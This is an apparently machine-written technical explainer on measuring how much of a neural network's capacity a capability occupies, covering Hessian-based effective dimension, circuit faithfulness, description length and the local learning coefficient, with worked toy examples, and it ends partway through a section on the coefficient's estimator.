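# Measuring How Much of a Neural Network's Capacity a Capability Occupies

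## What does it mean for a capability to occupy part of a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good outputs, and the network then uses that one set of weights for everything it does. A language model uses its few billion weights to translate French, subtract, close the brackets in a computer program and recall the date of a battle. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the network each capability takes up by counting directions in the space of weights, bits of information, and the parameters or connections that a network cannot do without. The counts often disagree, largely because they measure different things.

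The total capacity of a network is easier to measure than any one capability's share of it. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes, but the estimate doesn't show how that capacity is divided among arithmetic, French and knowledge of battles.

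Measuring how much of a network a capability occupies could help researchers understand learning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can reach the same accuracy by memorizing its training data, which uses a large fraction of the weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. Distinguishing the two would help predict how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers who compress networks want to know how much they can remove. Safety evaluators worry about capabilities that a model has but does not show. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with few resources may be able to elicit such a capability, whereas teaching a model something it lacks takes more information, and that the two cases can look identical in tests of the unmodified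 model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a measure could inform decisions about publishing a model's weights, since publishing weights that contain little information about an unsafe task does not make the task easier.

### Loss, curvature and circuits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If that probability is 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, or 2.08 nats with natural logarithms. As Donoway and colleagues explain, the loss is also the length of the message a sender needs to communicate the correct token, using a code built from the model's probabilities. Better predictions therefore give shorter messages, which is why bits come up so often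 in this subject.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra code length that results from using a code built for the wrong distribution. For example, encoding the tosses of a fair coin with a code built for a coin that lands heads three times in four takes about 0.21 extra bits per toss. The KL divergence between the outputs of two networks measures how differently the networks behave.

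One can picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weight settings. Near the bottom of a valley, at a setting w*, it rises approximately as

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the steepness along the landscape's principal directions. In a steep direction a small change of weights does harm, so the data pin the weights down there. In a direction with eigenvalue zero the weights can move, at least a little, at no cost. The Fisher information matrix is also a matrix of second derivatives, but of the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after a small change of weights. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out how the two are related: for the usual losses the Fisher matrix approximates the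 Hessian, and exactly matches it if the network fits its data perfectly. Real networks rarely do. The Fisher matrix then still tracks changes in what the network outputs, right or wrong, while the Hessian tracks changes in how well it scores.

Other methods work with parts of the network. Ablation overwrites a component's output with something uninformative and looks at what the network loses. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use three kinds of replacement: an average over many examples (mean ablation), the component's output on a different input (resample ablation), and a constant tuned to disturb the model as little as possible (optimal ablation). If one ablates everything outside a small set of components and the task survives, the set is a circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the word for any small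 selection of components and connections that, left to run by itself, keeps most of the whole model's score on the task. The usual grade for a circuit is its faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, write as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the task score, C is the circuit alone, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 scores as well as the whole network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a converse test, completeness, which holds that ablating only the circuit should lower the score about as much as ablating every component.

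Some circuits are very small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In one of these models, 12 nodes and 9 connections are enough to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

### What counts as a capability

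To measure how much of a network a capability occupies, we need to define the capability more precisely than "mathematics". Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a task by a probability distribution over inputs and a function that scores each output, and they count the task as solved when the expected score reaches a threshold. In this sense, a capability is performance at or above a stated score on a stated distribution of inputs, such as 90 percent correct on grade-school word problems.

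Some definitions are weaker or use different criteria. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a failed test does not prove that the competence is missing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages the score over distributions of both prompts and questions, and calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out. The plainer definition is easier to use for measurement because it doesn't require deciding what it would mean for a network to try. Under it, a model that fails on the bare question but succeeds with a hint lacks the capability on one distribution and has it on another. Researchers can then measure the size of the hint.

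The measured size of a capability depends on every part of the definition, perhaps most visibly on the threshold. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from pretrained models that got between 2.6 and 29.6 percent right. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 percent. To reach 78.4 percent, they used a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long. Both lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The threshold also matters when size is measured in parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and one that has been fully fine-tuned, or trained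 further on a particular task. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

The choice of what to score can matter as much. In a much-studied test called indirect object identification, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers found by hand a circuit that does this in the language model GPT-2 small. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Zhang and colleagues compared this circuit, and three found by automated methods, with the model's own choices. Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it gets right, but reproduced only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. To raise the hand-found circuit's share of reproduced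 errors from 14 to 75 percent, they had to put back 63 more pieces, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. Reproducing the model's right answers therefore takes fewer parts than reproducing its actual behaviour, including its mistakes. The replacement rule also affects the score. The hand-found circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

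*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) formalises the stricter choice as a behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs before and after its weights change. Two settings of the weights with equal average loss then count as equal only if they also give the same outputs on all the data.

The measured size of a circuit also depends on the distribution of inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. Yet in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, and connections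 found for one band helped on the others. The circuits' size varied with token frequency even though the computation appeared to stay the same in these tests. Some of a circuit's measured size is therefore noise from the search for it.

A circuit that is faithful on average over a distribution may not be faithful on every subset of it, although *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that faithfulness carries over to any subset. A narrow distribution may therefore need a larger circuit than a wide one that contains it. For example, the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small has an average faithfulness of 0.956, but on the prompts that the model gets wrong, the circuit mostly gives different answers from the model.

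### Occupied, needed and added cost

Even for a fixed capability, the word "capacity" is ambiguous. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) separate seven quantities called "capacity" and warn that comparisons require the same resource count. For a given capability, it helps to distinguish three amounts. The occupied capacity is what a trained network uses for the capability. The needed capacity is what the smallest network with the capability would use. The added capacity is what somebody must add to a given model before it shows the capability.

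A capability can occupy far more of a network than it needs, for example when the network has memorized something that follows a simple rule. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse transformer with an ordinary dense one that had comparable loss on their training text. They pruned each model (deleted parts while trying to keep the performance) to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss on simple coding tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, so the dense network used many more connections than the tasks required, at least by this method. However, weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run.

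There may also be no single part of the network that the capability occupies. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats it as a real possibility that two quite different circuits are both faithful on the same task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found such interchangeable circuits when they ran extraction repeatedly. One can still ask how large the smallest such circuit is.

The added cost is different again, because it counts only the information added to the network's existing weights. A 4,358-bit program can bring out grade-school arithmetic because the 32 billion weights it is applied to already do nearly all of the computation, and the program's length reveals almost nothing about how many of those weights are involved. *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, in many cases a few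 bits from a single example. Urdshals and colleagues cite an older result of the same kind, in which adjusting 200 parameters was enough to bring RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million, to within 90 percent of its full performance on a new task. They say it is unclear how that small number relates to the effective dimension of the pretrained model. A low added cost is therefore no evidence of a low occupied cost, and could well accompany a high one.

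The main families of measures sort themselves as follows.

| Measure | Unit | Cost it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension: a soft count of the weight directions that the data pin down | directions | occupied |
| Local learning coefficient: how fast the region of almost equal loss shrinks as the tolerance shrinks | directions, each counting one half in simple cases | occupied |
| Description length of the trained weights: how far they compress before the loss rises | bits | occupied |
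| Pruning a trained network down to a circuit | components or connections | occupied, and an upper limit on needed |
| Distillation: training a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one | parameters | needed, as an upper limit |
| Excess description length: what a given model absorbs from training examples | bits | added |
| Conditional task complexity: the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help | bits | added |

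The minimum capacity a capability needs is the hardest of these quantities to bound from below. Building a small network shows that its size is sufficient, but not that a smaller one would fail. Vergara-Browne and colleagues would like to measure the information a model contains about a task by taking the length of the shortest program that solves the task without any model and subtracting the length of the shortest program that solves it using the model. They cannot, because they have no good estimate of the first length.

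### What a good measure should do

To measure how much of a network a capability occupies, we need a unit for comparing the capability's share with the total. Different units, such as connections and bits, do not convert at a fixed rate. A circuit in a sparse transformer may have very few connections, but describing it in bits also requires specifying which of the many possible connections those are.

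A measure of the capacity a capability occupies should also be zero when the capability is absent, and a measure of the capacity needed to add it should be zero when the model already shows it. Random data make a good test. Donoway and colleagues show that their measure stays near zero when a model trains on random labels, since such labels have no structure that carries over to new examples. Morris and colleagues, however, filled their models to capacity with random data. The two results are consistent once the distribution is stated, because the network has a capability on the strings it memorized, which takes up much of its capacity, but has none on fresh random strings.

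A measure of how much of a network a capability occupies should not change when the same function is written with different weights. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an attention head, where only the product of two weight matrices affects the output. Doubling every entry of the first matrix and halving every entry of the second does not change the network's behavior, but it will change a measure that depends on the size of individual weights.

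Finally, the amount of capacity a capability occupies should behave predictably when we combine capabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explicitly assumes that these amounts add, writing the number of parameters in a model as the sum of a share for facts, a share for procedural skills such as reasoning, and a share for linguistic competence. This sum doesn't account for a weight that serves two purposes.

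### A network with four weights

A toy network makes these points easy to check. It has four weights, w₁ to w₄, and two capabilities. Capability A has the excess loss (the loss above its minimum)

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

and capability B has

(w₂ − 1)² + (w₃ − 1)².

The weight w₄ has no effect. We say the network has a capability when its excess loss on that capability is at most some small ε. For A, (w₁, w₂) must then lie within √ε of (1, 1), while w₃ and w₄ can take any value.

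Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the number of free directions from the number of weights to get an effective parameter count. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 for A, also 2 for B, and 4 − 1 = 3 for A and B together. The separate counts sum to 4, one more than the joint count, because both capabilities use w₂. One could assign w₂ to A, to B, or half to each, and the loss gives no basis for choosing among these.

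The number of weights A occupies, the number it needs, and the number that must change to add it differ even in this example. A occupies two weights in the trained network, but a network designed with w₁ and w₂ tied together as one shared weight could have A with only one. Adding A to a model with weights (0, 1, 1, 0), which has B but lacks A, requires changing one weight, w₁, from 0 to 1. Adding A to a model with weights (0, 0, 0, 0), which also lacks B, requires changing two.

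To test the requirement that rewriting should not matter, we can replace w₁ with a product of two weights, u × v. The network can compute the same functions as before, but it now has five weights. Raising u and lowering v so that the product stays at 1 does not change the function, which adds one free direction, so the count for A is still 5 − 3 = 2. The steepness does change. In the original network, the Hessian for A has an eigenvalue of 2 in the direction of w₁. In the rewritten network, the corresponding eigenvalue is 4 at u = v = 1 and 8.5 at u = 2, v = ½, even though the function is the same.

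## How many directions in weight space does a capability pin down?

In the four-weight network, each capability either fixes a weight or leaves it free, so the number of pinned directions equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. In a trained network, most eigenvalues are small but not zero, so we have to decide how much a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 should count relative to one with an eigenvalue of 100.

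MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, gave a standard answer, an effective number of parameters that later researchers call the effective dimension:

N(z) = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + z)

Here the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and z is a positive threshold. A direction much steeper than z adds almost 1 to the count, a much flatter one adds almost nothing, and a direction with eigenvalue exactly z adds one half. Five eigenvalues show how it works:

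| Eigenvalue | Contribution at z = 1 | Contribution at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.41 | 3.49 |

In Bayesian statistics, the threshold z is the inverse of each weight's variance before any data arrive, assuming each weight follows a bell curve. If the total loss on the data has curvature h in some direction, the data reduce the variance in that direction from 1/z to 1/(h + z). This removes a fraction h/(h + z) of the original variance, which is the amount the direction adds to the count. MacKay inferred z from the data rather than choosing it by hand. At the most probable value, z times the sum of the squared weights equals N(z).

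The total loss grows with the number of examples, and so does every eigenvalue. Doubling the data therefore has about the same effect on the count as halving z. A comparison between two capabilities tested on different numbers of examples should use the average loss and the same z for both.

### Restricting the count to one capability

To measure a single capability, one computes the matrix of second derivatives only on inputs that use that capability. For subtraction, one averages over subtraction problems and excludes other inputs, such as French text.

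In the four-weight network, the Hessian for capability A has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the count for A is 1.33 at z = 1 and 1.99 at z = 0.01. The counts for B are the same. The Hessian for the sum of the two losses has eigenvalues 2, 4, 2 and 0, so its count is 2.13 at z = 1 and 2.99 at z = 0.01. As z shrinks, the counts for A, B and the sum approach 2, 2 and 3, the whole-number counts from the previous section.

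Training a real network minimises the loss on all its data, not on subtraction alone, so the Hessian of the subtraction loss can have negative eigenvalues at the trained weights. MacKay's formula then no longer gives a sensible count. At z = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 contributes −1, and one of −0.99 contributes −99. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids this problem because the trained weights always minimise it, whatever the inputs. If that loss is the KL divergence, its Hessian at those weights is the Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. The Fisher matrix is therefore safer for a single capability, although it also counts directions that only change the network's wrong answers.

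The number of test inputs also limits the count. Bushnaq and colleagues show that, when squared error is the comparison, the Hessian is built entirely from the gradients of the network's outputs, with one gradient for each output on each example. A hundred prompts with one output number each can therefore pin down at most 100 directions, however much of the network the capability uses, so one would have to keep adding inputs until the count levels off.

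Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed something close to a single-capability matrix for a language model. They fine-tuned a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and took the loss only on the solution tokens, not the prompts. They tested whether the Hessian splits into separate blocks, one per layer, as many practical methods assume, and found that it did not. Leaving out the interactions between layers gave an average relative error of 1.21, and the resulting vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions (mean cosine similarity 0.004). They did not report the matrix's spectrum, so the experiment gives no count for coding, but it suggests that one cannot get such a count by treating each layer separately and adding up the results.

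### Two measures called effective dimension

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's count to modern networks to explain double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and estimated the effective dimension of each from 100 eigenvalues of the Hessian on the training data. Among the networks with a training loss below 0.1, the effective dimension correlated at 0.94 with the test loss. Wider networks had fewer pinned directions despite having more parameters, and they did better on new images.

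The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The logarithm of the path-norm, which depends only on the weights and ignores the shape of the loss, also reached 0.94, and it predicted the test error better (0.98 against 0.92). The sum over 100 eigenvalues also cannot exceed 100, so the experiment could rank the networks but could not measure how many directions each one used.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Maddox and colleagues tested more directly whether the count picks out directions that matter. They trained a network to classify points on a two-dimensional spiral. It had 2,181 parameters, few enough that they could compute every eigenvector. When they moved the weights about 10 units within the 500 flattest directions, half the length of the whole weight vector, no point's label changed. Moving the weights 0.1 units within the three steepest directions substantially changed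 the boundary between the classes.

Another measure with the same name starts from the Fisher matrix. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, used it to compare quantum with classical networks. They averaged over the whole space of possible weights, so their number describes an architecture and not any one trained network. A year later, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, introduced a local version, which averages only over a small ball around the trained weights. If the Fisher matrix barely changes within the ball, the local version is approximately

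d ≈ Σ log(1 + κfᵢ) / log κ, with κ = γn / (2π log n)

where the fᵢ are the Fisher eigenvalues, rescaled so that their average is 1, n is the number of data points, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

For the five eigenvalues in the table, with n = 60,000 and γ = 1, this formula gives 2.70. The steepest direction alone contributes 1.22, whereas MacKay's formula never gives a direction more than 1. Multiplying all five eigenvalues by 10 raises MacKay's count at z = 1 from 2.41 to 2.99, but this formula still gives 2.70 because it rescales the eigenvalues.

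The local version has no z, but n has a similar effect because it sets how small a difference counts. For a network with about 100,000 weights trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Abbas and colleagues report an effective dimension of 23,474 at n = 500,000 and 33,933 at n = 10 million. They also replaced between 20 and 100 percent of the training labels with random ones, and the effective dimension rose with the share of random labels. A measure of occupied capacity should rise in this case, since the network has to memorize random labels one by one. They used K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer. Granziol and Juarev's findings about interactions between layers suggest that it would be risky to use this approximation for language models.

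### Estimating the spectrum of a language model

The Hessian of a model with 150 million weights has more than 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Lanczos quadrature estimates its spectrum without ever writing it down. The method needs only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v, which one can get from two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

One starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes whatever part of the result points along the earlier vectors, and repeats this m times. The numbers collected on the way form an m × m matrix that a computer can easily diagonalise. Each of its m eigenvalues θⱼ comes with a weight ωⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. If the network has p parameters, θⱼ stands in for roughly pωⱼ of the true eigenvalues, and the effective dimension follows directly:

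N(z) ≈ p Σ ωⱼθⱼ / (θⱼ + z)

This sum covers the whole spectrum, including the small eigenvalues that a list of the top 100 leaves out.

As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, 2026). Meterez, Nair and colleagues ran 1,200 steps on a 150-million-parameter language model, enough to reach eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. The stored vectors for each saved version of the model took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. A single random starting vector was enough, and using 100 million tokens of text instead of 10 million made no significant difference. *WinQ* (2026), which applies the same method to compressing language models, uses only 200,000 tokens.

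Researchers have managed far fewer steps on the largest models. *HessFormer* (2025) reports spectra for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters but could not go beyond 10 steps, because the computed vectors stopped being perpendicular to one another and false copies of eigenvalues appeared. Granziol and Juarev also used 10 steps for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, 10 steps cover only a hundredfold range of eigenvalues. Ten steps were enough to reveal very large negative eigenvalues but are far too few to count directions.

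### A spectrum without a gap

MacKay's count is easiest to interpret if the spectrum has a gap between some large eigenvalues and the rest, which are close to zero. Any z inside the gap then gives nearly the same count. Maddox and colleagues described trained networks as having such a gap, based on earlier studies.

The deep spectra of Meterez and colleagues look different. They trained their model on 3 billion tokens of web text with small, medium and large batch sizes (the number of text sequences the model sees between updates). With small and medium batches, the spectrum had a head of large eigenvalues followed by a long tail. In the tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell off roughly as a power of i, a pattern that has no gap at any point. The exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a language model's usual loss is the same as the Fisher matrix, and about 0.65 for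 the Hessian.

The bend in the spectrum where the head meets the tail is a poor place to put the threshold, because a threshold there would mostly measure how many different outputs the network can give. The head had about as many eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary had tokens, 8,192. Earlier work on image classifiers had likewise found about as many outlying eigenvalues as classes. The head's directions also lay mostly in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token, while the tail's directions were spread over all kinds of layers, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts.

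A simplified example shows how much the choice of z matters in the tail. Suppose a network has 100 million weights and its i-th eigenvalue is C/i, a decay exponent close to the one measured for the Fisher matrix. If z equals the 100,000th eigenvalue, N(z) is about 690,000. If z equals the millionth eigenvalue, which is ten times smaller, N(z) is about 4.6 million. The first total is hard to interpret as a number of pinned directions, because about nine tenths of it comes from directions flatter than z, each of which adds less than one half.

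One can reasonably infer the threshold from the data, as MacKay did, or tie it to a difference that matters in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues consider how to choose the cutoff for their own related count an open problem, but suggest that someone who has trained several copies of a network could set it from the variation between the copies. One can also report N(z) over a range of thresholds instead of choosing one.

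Which of two capabilities occupies more capacity can depend on z, even when the same z is used for both. Suppose one capability has 10 directions with eigenvalue 100, and another has 100 directions with eigenvalue 0.1. At z = 10 the counts are 9.1 and 1.0, but at z = 0.01 they are 10.0 and 90.9. The first capability depends strongly on a few directions and the second weakly on many, and no single number shows both how many directions a capability depends on and how strongly. A comparison is only safe if the ranking is the same over the whole range of plausible values of z.

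The power law was also measured on general web text. The spectrum for one narrow capability could fall off more sharply, in which case the threshold would matter less.

### Rescaled weights

The eigenvalues also change when the same function is written with different weights. In the previous section, replacing w₁ with a product u × v changed an eigenvalue from 2 to 4 or 8.5, depending on how the product was split. At z = 0.01, the direction contributes between 0.995 and 0.999 in every case, so the change hardly matters. At z = 1, it contributes 0.67, 0.80 or 0.89. Rescaling barely affects the contributions when z is far below every nonzero eigenvalue, but no such z exists for a power-law spectrum.

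Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks with the same parameterization. Two capabilities of one network always share a parameterization, but changing it can still change how they compare. In the original four-weight network, A and B both have a count of 1.33 at z = 1. After the rewriting, with u = v = 1, A has a count of 1.47 and B still has 1.33, although neither capability has changed.

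The measure of Abbas and colleagues rescales the eigenvalues, but this removes only a factor common to all of them. For capability A in the rewritten network, with n = 60,000 and γ = 1 as before, the measure is about 2.25 when u = v = 1 and 2.20 when u = 2 and v = ½.

There is some evidence that the shape of the spectrum is more robust than its height. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, in effect rescales each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Meterez and colleagues computed the spectra with and without this rescaling and found the same exponent in the tail, especially for the Gauss–Newton matrix, though the whole tail could shift up or down. The rate at which the count grows as z falls may therefore be a more reliable property of a network than the count at any particular z.

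### Directions that are flat only at second order

A weight can be constrained even when its eigenvalue is zero. If the loss is w⁴, its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so MacKay's formula gives a count of zero pinned directions at any z. Yet w must stay within 0.1 of zero to keep the loss below 0.0001. A loss of w² would constrain it more tightly, to within 0.01.

Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the mixed case, a loss of c²w² + w⁴ with small c. Their effective parameter count depends on how fast the allowed region shrinks as the tolerated loss decreases. The count is one half when the tolerated loss is well above c⁴, where the fourth-order term limits w, and one when it is well below c⁴, where the second-order term does. The Hessian at w = 0 is 2c² at every tolerance, so it does not reflect this change.

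How much this matters in practice depends on how well a second-order approximation describes a real network, which Meterez and colleagues tested. They replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation around a saved version of the model, continued training on the approximation, and compared the result with ordinary training. When they started 90 percent of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for the next 8.4 to 10 percent of the whole run (10 percent was the most the test allowed). When they started halfway, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9 percent of the run, and with small and medium batches it failed almost at once. Near the end of training, second-order curvature therefore describes the loss well along the paths that training takes. The test is less informative about the flattest directions, where training may barely move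 the weights and where higher-order terms matter most.

Urdshals and colleagues write that the theoretical basis for estimating an effective dimension from the Hessian spectrum "remains weak". In their analysis, the number of bits needed to specify the weights grows as the tolerated loss shrinks. The steepness of the pinned directions adds only a fixed amount to that number, while how freely the weights can move in the remaining directions controls how fast it grows. The local learning coefficient measures this growth rate directly, from the volume of weight settings with almost equal loss, so it includes the effect of fourth-order constraints.

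## What does the local learning coefficient add, and can it be estimated?

Take a network whose weights w* sit at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that minimum by less than ε. For small ε, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed as a measure of the complexity of a single trained network. If m is 1, making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the volume 100^λ times smaller. If m is larger, there is also a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

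Four small examples, all with their minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves:

| Excess loss | Size of the region below ε | LLC | Nonzero Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (u + v)² | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | proportional to ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), roughly | 1/2 | 0 |

A loss of (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the two weights. The region where the loss is below ε is a strip whose width shrinks with √ε while its length stays the same, so the two weights count as one. With u²v², the region is a cross along both axes, since the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. The Hessian at the center of the cross is zero, so MacKay's count of pinned directions is zero there, even though moving both weights away from zero raises the loss. The LLC there is 1/2, the same as for one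 ordinary weight.

The logarithmic factor can distort an exponent measured at a finite tolerance. Within the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε). As ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, this area shrinks about sevenfold, which suggests an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5.

In the four-weight network, capability A confines (w₁, w₂) to a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so its LLC is 1. Capability B's LLC is also 1. Together they confine three weights to an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/2), so their joint LLC is 3/2. Doubling these LLCs gives 2, 2 and 3, the counts MacKay's formula approaches as its threshold z goes to zero.

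The LLC needs no threshold, and it does not change when we replace w₁ with a product u × v. Lau and colleagues prove that it is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of the weights, because such a change stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not λ. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 also affects only c. The drawback is that the LLC does not measure how strongly a capability depends on each direction. Of the two capabilities compared in the previous section, the one with 10 steep directions has an LLC of 5 and the one with 100 shallow directions has an LLC of 50. The second LLC would still be 50 if the shallow directions were a million times flatter.

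The LLC also depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w that blends two functions, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 where the model computes the identity and 1/16 where it computes the lookup table, even though the table takes far longer to describe. They think real networks are less contrived, but the example shows that the LLC measures how much capacity a function occupies in a given architecture, which can be a poor measure of how much the function needs.

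### Why the coefficient replaces half the parameter count

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models that break the assumptions of classical statistics. A model is regular if different weights always give different output distributions and the Fisher matrix never has a zero eigenvalue. Otherwise it is singular. Neural networks are singular because different weights can give the same outputs. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, also allows the kind of rescaling described in the first section for attention heads.

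In Bayesian statistics, the free energy measures how well a region of weight space accounts for n training examples:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

Here L is the average loss on the examples and φ is the prior, the distribution of the weights before any data arrive. Settings whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

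F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models. In a singular model λ is usually smaller, so this penalty is too high.

With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so reducing the LLC by 100 lowers the free energy by about 1,380 nats, enough to offset a training loss that is 0.0014 nats per example higher. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) explains that when two solutions fit about equally well, the one with the smaller LLC receives more and more of the Bayesian probability as n grows. However, ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and Lau and colleagues only suspect that it favors low coefficients in the same way.

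### How the estimator works

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by letting the weights wander around w* at random and recording how much the loss rises. They start by defining a probability distribution over weight settings:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favors settings with a low loss, and the second keeps the weights near w*. The factor β, called the inverse temperature, is 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so the weights can reach somewhat higher losses than they would with β = 1.

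They then draw samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η · noise

where η is the step size, a small random batch of examples supplies the gradient, and the noise is a separate draw from a standard bell curve for each weight. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at w*)

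To see why this works, suppose that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The amount of weight space with excess loss near e is then proportional to e^(λ−1), and the distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβe). The average of e is exactly λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

Each setting of the sampler can spoil the estimate:

| Setting | What it does | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | sets how far the loss can rise | the theory supports only values close to 1/log n for large n |
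| Localization γ | holds the weights near w* | if too strong, it drowns out the shape of the loss; if too weak, the weights can drift to a lower loss |
| Step size η | sets how far each update moves | if too small, the sampler never settles and the estimate is too low; if too large, the estimate is too high or the run breaks down |
| Number of steps | gives the sampler time to settle | too few give an estimate that is too low |

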